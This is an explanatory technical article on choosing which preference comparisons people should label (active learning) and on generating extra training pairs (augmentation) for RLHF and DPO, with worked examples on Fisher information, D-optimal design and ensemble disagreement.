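# Active learning and data augmentation for human preference data

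## Preference data and two ways to get more from it

Developers of language models show people a prompt and two model responses to it and ask them to mark the response they prefer. The prompt, the two responses and the mark make up a preference pair. Developers train a model on many thousands of these pairs so that it writes more of what people like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

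Human judgments are the costly part of preference data. A team can try to train a better model on the same labelling budget in two ways. Active learning means choosing which comparisons people judge so that each label improves the model more. Augmentation means making more training pairs from the labels the team already has, without collecting new human judgments.

### What a preference pair records

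*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The label records that the person preferred GPT-4's answer, but not whether they cared about the correct name, the full sentence or the advice to check.

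Such a label takes more work than clicking on the better response. For the open dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged every comparison independently, and the final label averages the three scores that agree best. Apple's graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 percent of the preference data that the company sampled, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much careful judging helps a model that learns to score responses. Annotators' work raised the model's average benchmark result by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidance for each comparison.

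### How training uses the labels

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a score. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, and then fit it to preference pairs so that preferred responses score higher. To connect scores with labels they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the difference between the scores r(A) and r(B):

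P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores GPT-4's answer at 2.0 and the two-word answer at 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 0.73 probability that GPT-4's answer is preferred. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The training program does this by minimising the average of −ln P over all pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the label people chose. The South African pair contributes −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person had preferred "Jacob Zuma", it would have contributed 1.31. Each pair moves its two scores in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second, and only 0.01 when the model already gave the chosen response a 99 percent chance.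 A label that the model already predicted with confidence therefore changes it very little, and most of active learning is based on this.

Once a team has a reward model, it trains the policy, the language model that will answer users, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training. Without the penalty, the policy tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

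Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward r, the policy π that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales. Solving for r gives β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels from the difference between their scores. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r(A) − r(B):

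β × [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 6 and lowered that of the other by 4. The expression then equals 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, which again gives a probability of 0.73. DPO thus fits the policy directly to the labels, using the same preference pairs as reward-model training and the same assumption about how people choose.

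### Whose responses people compare

The responses in a pair can come from any source. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs whose responses come from the policy in training or from a recent checkpoint of it. All other pairs are off-policy. The South African pair, for example, is off-policy for anyone now training a different model.

Training on a model's own responses can work much better or much worse than training on stored ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, trained three models with DPO, once on stored responses and once on the model's own. A single automatic preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets so that they reflected the same preferences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points of win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from its own responses and 3.1 from the stored ones. Zephyr, which started from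 a much lower win rate, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from the stored ones. After that round on stored data, Zephyr gained more from its own responses (12.5 points) than from stored ones (3.0). Phi-2, the smallest of the three, lost 1.6 points when it trained on its own responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need varied responses early in alignment and later benefit from higher-quality responses of their own.

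Stored labels therefore become outdated as the policy improves. The policy can generate millions of new responses, but the new pairs have no labels. Somebody has to decide which pairs to spend the human labelling budget on and what to do with the rest.

### The two operations defined

Active learning starts with a pool of unlabelled comparisons and a budget of labels. An acquisition rule, a formula that estimates how useful each label would be, ranks the pool. People judge the top-ranked comparisons, the team retrains the model on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the aim as reaching a desired performance with as few labels as possible. A fair test measures active learning against a random baseline, which uses the same number of labels on randomly chosen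 comparisons.

Augmentation produces more training pairs from a fixed set of human labels. One method is transformation, in which a team edits or recombines labelled pairs so that the new label follows from the old one or from a stated rule. The other is pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels pairs that no person has judged. Kaufmann and colleagues use "augmentation" only for new examples made from labelled data, and they class pseudo-labelling as semi-supervised training. The wider sense is more useful to someone who pays for labels, since neither method requires new human labels.

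| | Active learning | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Unlabelled comparisons, and usually a current model to rank them | Labelled pairs; for pseudo-labels, unlabelled pairs as well |
| Costs | One or more human judgments per chosen comparison, plus computing to write and rank candidates | Computing to write, label and check pairs |
| Adds | New human judgments | More pairs, with labels from old labels, a rule or a model |
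| Must assume | Labels on the chosen comparisons improve the model more than labels on random ones | People would have given the derived label |

Active learning and data augmentation both take a fair amount of computing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) has thirty language models answer each prompt, and a selection rule picks two of the answers for comparison. The other 28 go unused. For augmentation, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts from about 60,000 pairs and has Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write roughly eleven times as many new ones. After checks and filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times its original size.

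The assumption in the last row also takes different forms. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new pairs by perturbing a language model's internal numerical representations of labelled responses, without writing any new text. To justify copying the original labels, they need a mathematical argument that the new pairs approximately keep the original order of preference.

### One labelled pair and a pool of five

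Suppose a team has only one human label, for the South African pair, along with five unlabeled comparisons and a usable reward model from an earlier project. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Comparison | Response A | Response B | Predicted chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital of Australia | Canberra | Sydney | 0.97 |
| 2. Sorting function in Python | Runs | Crashes | 0.94 |
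| 3. What is a mortgage? | Plain explanation | Technical explanation | 0.70 |
| 4. President of South Africa | Ramaphosa, with advice to check | Ramaphosa, nothing more | 0.58 |
| 5. Condolence note to a colleague | Two paragraphs | Two sentences | 0.51 |

The budget covers two labels. The simplest active learning rule is to ask people about the comparisons where the prediction is closest to even, which here are 4 and 5. Suppose people prefer the bare "Ramaphosa" and the two-sentence note. The team now has three pairs and three human judgments. The answer on comparison 4 also helps explain the original label, since the advice to check was probably not why GPT-4's answer won. A random draw of two comparisons would have included comparison 1 or 2 seven times out of ten, and people would almost certainly have confirmed the reward model's prediction there. A weakness of the rule is that the prediction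 for comparison 5 may be near 0.5 because people's tastes in condolence notes differ, in which case the team would learn little from one more label.

Augmentation adds training pairs without using any of the budget. The team can have a language model reword both answers in the South African pair and keep the label. It can also put a wrong name into GPT-4's answer, pair the altered version with the original, and label the original as better, on the assumption that a wrong name makes an answer worse. Finally, it can have the reward model label every comparison where its prediction exceeds 0.9, which adds comparisons 1 and 2. The team then has five labelled pairs, only one of which a human judged. Swapping the order of the two responses would add nothing here, because the reward model scores each response separately. It helps only with a model that reads both responses at once and may favour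 one position.

Active learning selected the comparisons with the least certain predictions, while pseudo-labelling selected those with the most certain ones. Their errors also differ. If the rewording drops the advice to check, and the person had preferred the response for that advice, the new pair has a wrong label and nothing in the procedure will detect it.

### Where new information can come from

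An inequality from information theory puts a limit on what augmentation can do. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to synthetic training data in general. Let X be the thing the model should learn, here what people prefer. Let D be the data in hand, Z the trained model, and S any signal from outside that enters the training. Write I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

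I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information the outside signal adds about X beyond what the data already provided. Without such a signal, the term is zero, and rewriting, resampling or retraining cannot give the model more information about people than the labels contained. Random variation in the generated text does not help either, because it provides no evidence about anyone's preferences.

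Most augmentation brings in an outside signal. The reworded pair relies on a language model's knowledge of which wordings mean the same thing, and the spoiled pair relies on the rule about wrong names. A pseudo-label relies on whatever the labelling model learned earlier, which can include a good deal about people. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a language model that learns that people dislike breakage by learning to complete a sentence about Frank, who was mad that his vacuum robot broke the vase. Augmented pairs can pass all of this on to a reward model, but they add no new human judgment, because nobody has looked at the two condolence notes and chosen one. A human label is also an outside signal, and active learning can be understood as the search for the question whose answer makes the last term largest.

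If the pseudo-labels come from a model that learned only from D, they add no information about preferences from outside D. Li and colleagues report on a judge model that had to infer its own grading criteria and then trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It graded the same responses each round but accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected almost all of them.

Transforming labelled data can help even when no knowledge comes in from elsewhere. The inequality limits how much information the data contain, but it doesn't determine how much of it a learner with finite computing can extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on this difference. It defines epiplexity as the structure that a learner with limited computing can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase it. Its usual example is AlphaZero, which reached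 superhuman play from the rules of a game and a training algorithm, without any human games. Augmentation may work the same way. In the South African pair, the answer with the correct name is also longer. Adding a second pair whose answers have equal length and differ only in the name makes the relevant feature much easier to learn. The paper notes that epiplexity does not measure whether the extracted structure matters for a particular task. On this account, a team can gain a lot from augmentation but still cannot discover a preference that none of its sources contains.

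### Cases near the border

Published methods often combine active learning and data augmentation, and papers use the names loosely. In most unclear cases, a step counts as active learning if a person gives a new judgment and as data augmentation otherwise.

A label from an AI judge is a pseudo-label, even if an active learning rule selected the comparison. Melikidze and colleagues actively select from the 435 possible pairs of thirty responses, but a large language model judges the selected pairs. They get equal or better performance with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. This is good evidence for the selection rule but weaker evidence that it would save human labour, since human annotators bring disagreements of their own. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) combines active selection with pseudo-labelling. People label the selected comparisons, an AI labels the rest, and the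 model is trained on all of them with DPO.

Readers should check whether labels described as human came from people. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents UltraFeedback, its starting dataset, as human preference data, but the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues lists it as AI feedback. The source of the labels made a difference in the Skywork experiments, where filtering new pairs by plain AI annotation improved the reward model by 0.1 points and human curation improved it by 2.3. The Skywork team suspects that weak AI judges explain part of the gap, so a stronger judge may well narrow it.

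A developer can also create preference pairs without judging the responses. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fixes the label first, then instructs a language model to write a second response that is better or worse than the first. This augments the data by a stated rule and reduces labelling errors, but the responses differ from what the model would write without that instruction.

Filtering a labelled set produces no pairs or judgments, so it is neither active learning nor data augmentation, but it can still matter a great deal. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One of the best removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, this raised the average reward of the resulting model's responses from 6.3 to 8.5.

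Relabelling by people uses labelling budget, and it counts as active learning when a rule picks the pairs. Relabelling by a model produces pseudo-labels, which can make results worse. When Yeh and Li flipped the labels that a voting committee had outvoted, instead of removing those pairs, the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.2. But when the Skywork team took pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, reversed their labels and added them to its 26 million good ones, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Skywork's pipeline checked labels against human-verified data, which the voting committee lacked, and that probably explains some of the difference.

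Choosing prompts and choosing response pairs are both active learning, provided the choice comes before the label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects response pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, and found that these made labelling more efficient. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts, keeping the 10% on which a model's preferences between responses vary most. Training on that 10% beat the best result from the full dataset by 0.5 to 1.8 points on three measures. The labels, again from UltraFeedback, already existed, but the rule doesn't use them, so a team could apply it before paying for any. A rule that needs the label, such as dropping pairs whose preferred response scores too low, can only filter data that is already labelled.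 Apple's prompt selection isn't active learning either, because the company used it to pick prompts for reinforcement learning, where automatic rewards score the responses and no human labels are needed.

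## How to choose which comparisons people should judge

The active learning loop has six steps. Research papers are mostly about one of them, scoring pairs with an acquisition rule, but the other five determine which pairs the rule can choose from and the actual cost of each label.

### The loop and its costs

| Step | What the team can choose | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gather prompts | Which prompts, and how many | Little, if users or an existing dataset supply them |
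| Sample responses | Which model writes them, how many per prompt, how varied | Computing for every response, including those nobody will compare |
| Score candidate pairs | The acquisition rule | A pass of the reward model over every response, or a gradient calculation for some rules |
| Pick a batch | Its size, and whether its pairs must differ from each other | Little computing, but a large batch relies longer on an outdated model |
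| Label | Which annotators judge each pair, and how many | Human time |
| Retrain | Whether to update the model or restart from the original weights | Computing, and idle annotators if they have to wait |

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with DPO on a task of summarising Reddit posts. In the fullest version, each round began with 8,192 prompts. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt so that the team could estimate its uncertainty, and the team kept the 2,048 most uncertain prompts. The policy then wrote a pair of responses to each of these, and GPT-4 judged the 128 top-ranked pairs. The policy therefore generated about 540 responses for every label. After each round, the team retrained from the original weights on all the labels so far, assuming that labels cost more than computing. Because GPT-4 provided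 the labels, the experiment did not test that assumption for human annotators.

An acquisition rule can only choose among the responses that the sampling step produced. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) samples sixteen responses per prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. It draws each token from the five most likely tokens so that the responses vary. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) generates new responses to every prompt in every round so that the pairs stay on-policy.

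Some rules also require annotators to judge more responses than end up in the finished pairs. Melikidze and colleagues compare rules that each produce one pair per prompt. Most require an annotator to look at two responses, but the original UltraFeedback recipe requires four, and a rule that pairs the best response with the worst requires judgments of all thirty. That last rule would quickly use up a budget for human annotators.

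### How much one label can reveal

Suppose the reward for a response depends on a single feature, such as how many of the user's questions it answers, and equals θ times that feature. Nobody knows the weight θ, and the labels are the only evidence about it. If the features of two responses differ by x, the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−θx) that people prefer the response with more of the feature. Statisticians measure how much a label reveals about θ by its Fisher information, which here is

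p(1 − p)x²

The information from separate labels adds up. With many labels, the variance of the estimated θ is roughly one divided by the total. For θ = 1 the values are:

| Feature difference x | p | p(1 − p) | Information p(1 − p)x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when people are equally likely to choose either response. The factor x² is there because a change in θ shifts the predicted probability more when the responses differ more. At x = 0 the two responses are equal in the only feature that counts, so the choice between them cannot depend on θ. At x = 4 people choose the better response 98 percent of the time, and that percentage would be nearly the same if θ were somewhat larger or smaller. The information peaks at a difference of about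 2.4, where people choose the better response 92 percent of the time. Ten labels at x = 2 give about as much information as 21 labels at x = 1. The simplest active learning rule picks the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to even, so it would choose x = 0, where a label gives no information about θ.

Real reward models have thousands of features. Shen and colleagues use the numbers in the model's last layer before the score, so that x becomes a vector of differences. The information becomes a matrix, and a D-optimal design picks the batch of pairs C with the largest determinant:

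score(C) = det( Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ )

The sum runs over the pairs in C, and p comes from the current reward model. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of weights that remain plausible after labelling. The rule therefore favours pairs that differ in many ways and have moderate differences in reward. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with too large a difference in reward to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. A variant adds the matrix from all earlier labels, so that each batch provides information the earlier ones lacked. Both versions depend on the last layer's features, so if these do not represent whether a claim is true, the model cannot learn how much people care about truth, whichever pairs are chosen.

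The same calculation helps to match annotators with comparisons. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes models that give each annotator a reliability β and replace θx by βθx in the formula for p. If the team knows β, the information in a label becomes β²p(1 − p)x². At x = 1, a label from an annotator with β = 2 provides 0.42 units of information, and one from an annotator with β = 0.5 provides only 0.06. At x = 4 the order reverses, with 0.02 for the reliable annotator and 0.42 for the unreliable one. The reliable annotator's answer is then almost certain in advance, while the other's occasional errors help to show how large the gap is. Careful annotators are thus most useful on close comparisons, and it helps to choose the annotator and the pair together. In practice the team has to estimate β from the labels, and Liu and colleagues note that one person can be reliable on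 some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

### When near-ties are the better target

D-optimal design aims at accurate weights. A team may care only about whether the reward model ranks each pair correctly, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* derives a different rule for that aim. Each pair has a predicted margin m, the difference between its two scores, and a confidence interval that extends a distance w on either side of m. Once the interval excludes zero, the ranking is settled and another label on that pair adds nothing to it. The rule picks the pair with the largest

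w − |m|

Suppose one pair has a margin of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.2 ± 0.5. A rule based only on interval width would choose the first pair, even though its whole interval, from 1 to 5, is above zero. The near-tie rule scores the first pair −1 and the second 0.3, so it chooses the second.

The near-tie rule can need far fewer labels than the width-only rule. Suppose there are 100 pairs with no features in common, so a label on one gives no information about the others. Ninety-nine have a true margin of 1, and the last has a margin of 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair's ranking grows with one over the margin squared. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each easy pair needs 1 label and the hard pair needs 100. The width-only rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets about 100, for a total of 10,000. The near-tie rule drops each easy pair once its ranking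 is settled, so it needs about 200 in total.

A tie can be informative when responses have several features, unlike in the Fisher information example, where it gave no information. All pairs in that example shared a single weight, so easy comparisons were enough to establish its sign, which determined the ranking of every pair. A tie also meant that the responses were identical in everything that counted. With several features, two responses can differ greatly and still tie. Suppose accuracy and clarity both have a weight of 1, and response A is two points more accurate while response B is two points clearer. The margin is zero, but the label is informative because it gives evidence about which quality people value more.

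Near-ties are therefore the right target when a team wants every pair ranked correctly, the nearly tied responses differ in substance, and labels on easy pairs don't determine how the hard ones rank. The proofs also assume that the reward is linear in known features, that no pair is an exact tie, and that feature differences have a length of at most 1. This limit removes much of the advantage that large differences had in the Fisher example, so the factor p(1 − p), which favours ties, matters more.

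The guarantee for the paper's main algorithm also requires people to label all the selected pairs again at the end, because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier labels did not influence the choice of pairs. A simpler version applies w − |m| at each step without the final round, but it lacks the general guarantee. On a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses, published by the AI company Anthropic, D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while choosing the most evenly matched pairs started slowly and caught up. The combined rule did well at both stages, which fits its formula because the width varies most between pairs early on and the margin determines the choice later.

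When the aim is instead to train a policy directly, Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing pairs by uncertainty alone produced worse DPO data than choosing them at random, and that their own rules, which select pairs with large gaps in quality, produced better data.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The interval width w comes from a formula for linear models. For a neural reward model, a common substitute is an ensemble: the team trains several versions of the model and looks for pairs on which their predictions differ. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, choose for each prompt the pair of responses with the largest

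Var over z of p_z(A preferred to B)

Here p_z is the probability predicted by the z-th of 100 small networks, or heads, that share one large language model. Each head also includes a random network that stays fixed during training, which makes the heads' predictions differ until there are enough labels for them to agree. The heads add less than 5 percent to the model's parameters, so the ensemble takes much less compute than 100 separate reward models.

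One of the paper's prompts asks whether a remark about drinking water has positive or negative sentiment. The pair of answers with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label could only show which wording people prefer. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", where a label also shows which answer people consider right. An untrained ensemble produced these variances, and the ranking of pairs changes as labels come in.

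The experiments don't show how well the variance across heads tracks the reward model's real errors. A larger reward model supplied the labels, drawing every choice from a single set of scores. No single set of scores can reproduce all the ways human annotators disagree with each other.

### Rules for DPO

A team that uses DPO has no separate reward model to score pairs, so Muldrew and colleagues take both of their scores from the policy π. The first score is the entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt, which they estimate from N sampled responses:

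entropy(prompt) ≈ −(1/N) × Σ log π(response | prompt)

The policy's entropy is high when it spreads its probability over many different responses. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, prompts that call for long answers also tend to score high. This measure differs from the entropy of the predicted label, which is highest when p = 0.5 and therefore selects near-ties. The two are easy to confuse, and Shen and colleagues attribute label entropy to Muldrew's paper.

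The second score is the margin between the implicit rewards of the two responses, where r is β × log(π/π_ref) as in the derivation of DPO:

margin(A, B) = |r(A) − r(B)|

The rule selects the pairs with the largest margins rather than near-ties. Muldrew and colleagues reason that confident predictions are sometimes wrong, and that DPO makes its largest updates on confident errors. They found many such errors among the selected pairs.

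The arithmetic only partly supports this explanation. As in reward-model training, a label's weight in the update is 1 − P. For a margin of 3, that weight is 0.05 if the annotator agrees with the model and 0.95 if not. For a tie, it is 0.5 either way. Confident predictions therefore have a higher average weight than ties only if they are wrong more than half the time. The rule may also work because the size of the update depends on how much the two responses differ, and responses with very different implicit rewards probably differ a lot in other ways too. That would be the same effect as the factor x² in the Fisher information.

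The margin cannot rank pairs in the first round because the policy still equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs tie. In the experiments, the first 128 labels accordingly gave no clear advantage over labels for randomly chosen pairs.

### Covering the space of comparisons

A team without a useful model can still avoid asking almost the same question twice. It represents each comparison as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and spreads its labels over the resulting space. The k-center method looks for k comparisons such that the farthest unselected comparison is as close as possible to a selected one. Finding the best set is too slow for large pools, so the usual algorithm adds one comparison at a time. Given the set S selected so far, it picks the candidate u with the largest

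min over s in S of ‖e(u) − e(s)‖

where e is the embedding. In words, it finds each candidate's nearest selected neighbour and takes the candidate whose nearest neighbour is farthest away. Sener and Savarese introduced this form of active learning for image classifiers in 2017.

For preference data, the team can embed the prompt to cover the range of topics, or embed the difference between two responses to cover the range of contrasts. The order of the responses should not matter, so a team that embeds differences must treat comparisons with embeddings x and −x as identical.

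Coverage needs no predictions, so it suits a first round or choosing the comparisons whose labels will train a labelling model. But it treats all differences as equally important. A garbled response or a prompt in an unusual format lies far from everything else, so k-center selects it early, even if a label on it would teach the model very little. Coverage also ignores how likely people are to prefer each response, so it can select comparisons with an obvious answer.

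### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

Most projects draw their prompts at random and apply an acquisition rule only to the responses. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose both together. For every candidate pair with feature difference x they compute

b = √(xᵀH⁻¹x)

where H is the information matrix from all labels so far, plus a small constant on its diagonal so that it has an inverse. The score is high when x points in a direction that earlier labels have hardly covered. The algorithm finds the highest-scoring pair for each prompt, and then takes the prompt whose pair has the highest score.

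The paper also proves that drawing prompts uniformly can leave an error that does not shrink. The proof constructs a case with N prompts and two responses to each. The feature difference between the responses is (1, 0) for every prompt except one rare prompt, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights point in the direction (1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by the same margin for every prompt.

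If T is far smaller than N, a uniform draw of T labels will probably miss the rare prompt. All the labels then concern the first feature, so the fitted model puts all its weight on that feature. The better response to the rare prompt has less of it, so the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, which is 98 percent for 100 labels and 10,000 prompts.

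Active selection would choose the rare prompt for its first or second label, because one label on an ordinary prompt leaves the rare prompt's direction the least certain. One label on each kind of prompt is enough for the fit to recover the true direction if both labels favour the better response, because the true direction lies exactly midway between the two feature differences. More generally, Das and colleagues prove that when the reward is linear, their algorithm's error falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

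The proof measures error on the worst prompt. In the constructed case, uniform sampling gets 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 right, so the failure would barely affect an average over prompts. The theorem is therefore a good reason to choose prompts actively when a rare kind of request matters a great deal, such as when a few users of a general assistant describe a medical emergency, but it does not show that random prompts are a poor choice for an ordinary dataset.

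### Why a batch needs variety

Retraining the model after every label would be slow, so annotators receive pairs in batches. If a rule scores each pair separately, the highest-scoring pairs may be near-copies, and labels after the first would then add little information.

The determinant accounts for this overlap. Suppose three pairs have feature differences of (2, 0), (1.9, 0.1) and (0, 1), and p(1 − p) is 0.2 for each. Taken separately, the first two pairs carry the most information, but the determinant for a batch of those two is only 0.0016 because their feature differences point in almost the same direction. A batch of the first and third has a determinant of 0.16, a hundred times as much.

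A pool of 20,000 pairs has too many possible batches to check them all. Shen and colleagues start from the information matrix of the whole pool and score each pair by how strongly its weight affects the determinant. Each pair in a cluster of near-copies gets a low score because the others already cover its direction. Lin and colleagues pick pairs one at a time and update the matrix after each pick, which lowers the scores of similar pairs before the next choice. These updates need no labels because their matrix depends only on which pairs the rule has selected. The practical version of the algorithm by Das and colleagues takes the top-scoring pairs without updating between picks, so near-copies can fill a batch.

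Lin and colleagues use gradients as features, which measure how the implicit reward of a response would change with each of the policy's parameters. This makes the selection depend on the model being trained, but a full gradient is as large as the model, so they compute it only for a small set of added parameters and compress the result to a few thousand numbers. Running the policy forwards and backwards over every candidate still takes most of the computing time. Gradients also tend to be smaller for long texts, which would bias the selection towards short responses, so they scale all gradients to the same magnitude.

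Smaller batches are another way to avoid redundant labels, but they require more frequent retraining. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons and found that D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, while the other selection rules showed no clear trend. Their reward model was a small network on top of stored embeddings, and retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes. A team that has to retrain a full language model will probably need larger batches, which makes variety within each batch more important.

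### When the model's uncertainty is wrong

Most acquisition rules rely on the current model's predictions, so a badly calibrated model leads the team to label the wrong pairs. In the one-feature example, suppose the true θ is 1 but the current estimate is 3, which makes the model overconfident. The formula then puts the most informative difference at x = 0.8 instead of 2.4. A label at x = 0.8 has a true information of 0.14, less than a third of the 0.44 at x = 2.4. New labels will correct the estimate, but the team will learn little from the early ones.

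The heads of an ensemble share one language model and the same labels, so they can share a mistake. If the first labels happened to favour long answers, all the heads may confidently predict that people prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one. The variance between their predictions is then close to zero, so a rule that selects high-variance pairs skips this one and the mistake persists. Random selection would sometimes include such pairs. The heads may also disagree about garbled text just because they were trained on so little of it, and the rule then uses labels on responses that no policy is likely to produce.

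A team can check for both problems by setting aside part of its budget for random comparisons. When the model gives a response in these comparisons a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people should prefer it about 70 percent of the time. The ensemble should also make more errors on pairs where its members disagree than on the rest. The actively chosen comparisons cannot replace the random ones in this check, because the rule selected them for being unusual.

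Active selection can also magnify errors in the labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) analyses the case where a language model is the judge. Suppose the judge overrates formal language in emails and underrates it in essays, so that the errors cancel out over the whole pool. If the selection rule picks mostly emails, the errors no longer cancel, and the reward model learns to overrate formality. Checking the judge on a random sample would not reveal this, so the paper's selection rule accounts for the judge's errors.

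### When people disagree with each other

The prediction for the two condolence notes may be near 0.5 because people's tastes are divided, not because evidence is missing. If so, it will stay near 0.5 however many labels the team collects. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer the longer note. The team would need about 10,000 labels to establish that this is a majority with a margin of two standard errors, but only 21 if 70 percent preferred it. A near-tie rule is designed to rank every pair correctly, so it favors pairs with a nearly even split, which take the most labels to rank. The theory has to exclude exact ties because no number of labels would settle them. Ranking a nearly even pair also has little value, since a policy that writes the less popular note pleases 49 people in 100 instead of 51.

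An ensemble can tell divided tastes from missing evidence. Suppose every head gives the longer note a probability of 0.51. For another comparison, half the heads predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Both comparisons have an average prediction near 0.5, so a rule based on that average treats them alike. The variance across heads is zero for the notes and 0.16 for the other comparison. A method called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, which Shen and colleagues include in their tests, makes the same distinction with entropy:

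information = H(average of p_z) − average of H(p_z)

Here H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. The first term measures the total uncertainty about the label, and the second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the team knew which head was right. For the condolence notes, the terms are equal, so the information is zero. For the other comparison, they are 1 bit and 0.47 bits, so a label would provide an expected 0.53 bits of information. The rule relies on the ensemble to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so if the heads disagree about the notes for an accidental reason, it will still send them for labelling.

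Whether disagreement counts as irreducible also depends on the model's inputs. If older people prefer the longer note and younger people the shorter one, a reward model that sees only the text will keep predicting 0.5 however many labels it gets. A model that also receives the annotator's age could learn the pattern from more labels. Liu and colleagues describe such reward models and argue that a team first has to decide whether to estimate the average preferences of everyone, those of a group, or those of each user.

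Some evidence suggests that disagreement among real annotators cancels the benefit of active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods on simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot hand. In the main experiments, a program supplies the labels and always prefers the behaviour with the higher total reward. When the labels came from a crowd of people instead, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. This may be due as much to the reward models as to the selection rule, because none of the methods predicted the crowd's choices well and the paper's own method assumes a single annotator.

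## How much careful choice gains over random sampling

Two 2026 studies compared active selection with a random baseline and came to opposite conclusions. Melikidze and colleagues found that active selection matched or beat random selection with as little as one-sixth of the labelled pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain. The two teams chose from very different sets of responses and used different selection rules, and both differences probably matter.

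### Choosing among thirty models' responses

Melikidze and colleagues collected answers to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts from thirty models. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so their answers varied widely in quality. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a fixed reward model predicted a score for every response, with lower and upper bounds. Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, labelled one selected pair per prompt, and the team updated the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

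The team's two new rules look for pairs with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the responses A and B with the largest optimistic gap:

upper bound of r(A) − lower bound of r(B)

Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response between that response's bounds and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest.

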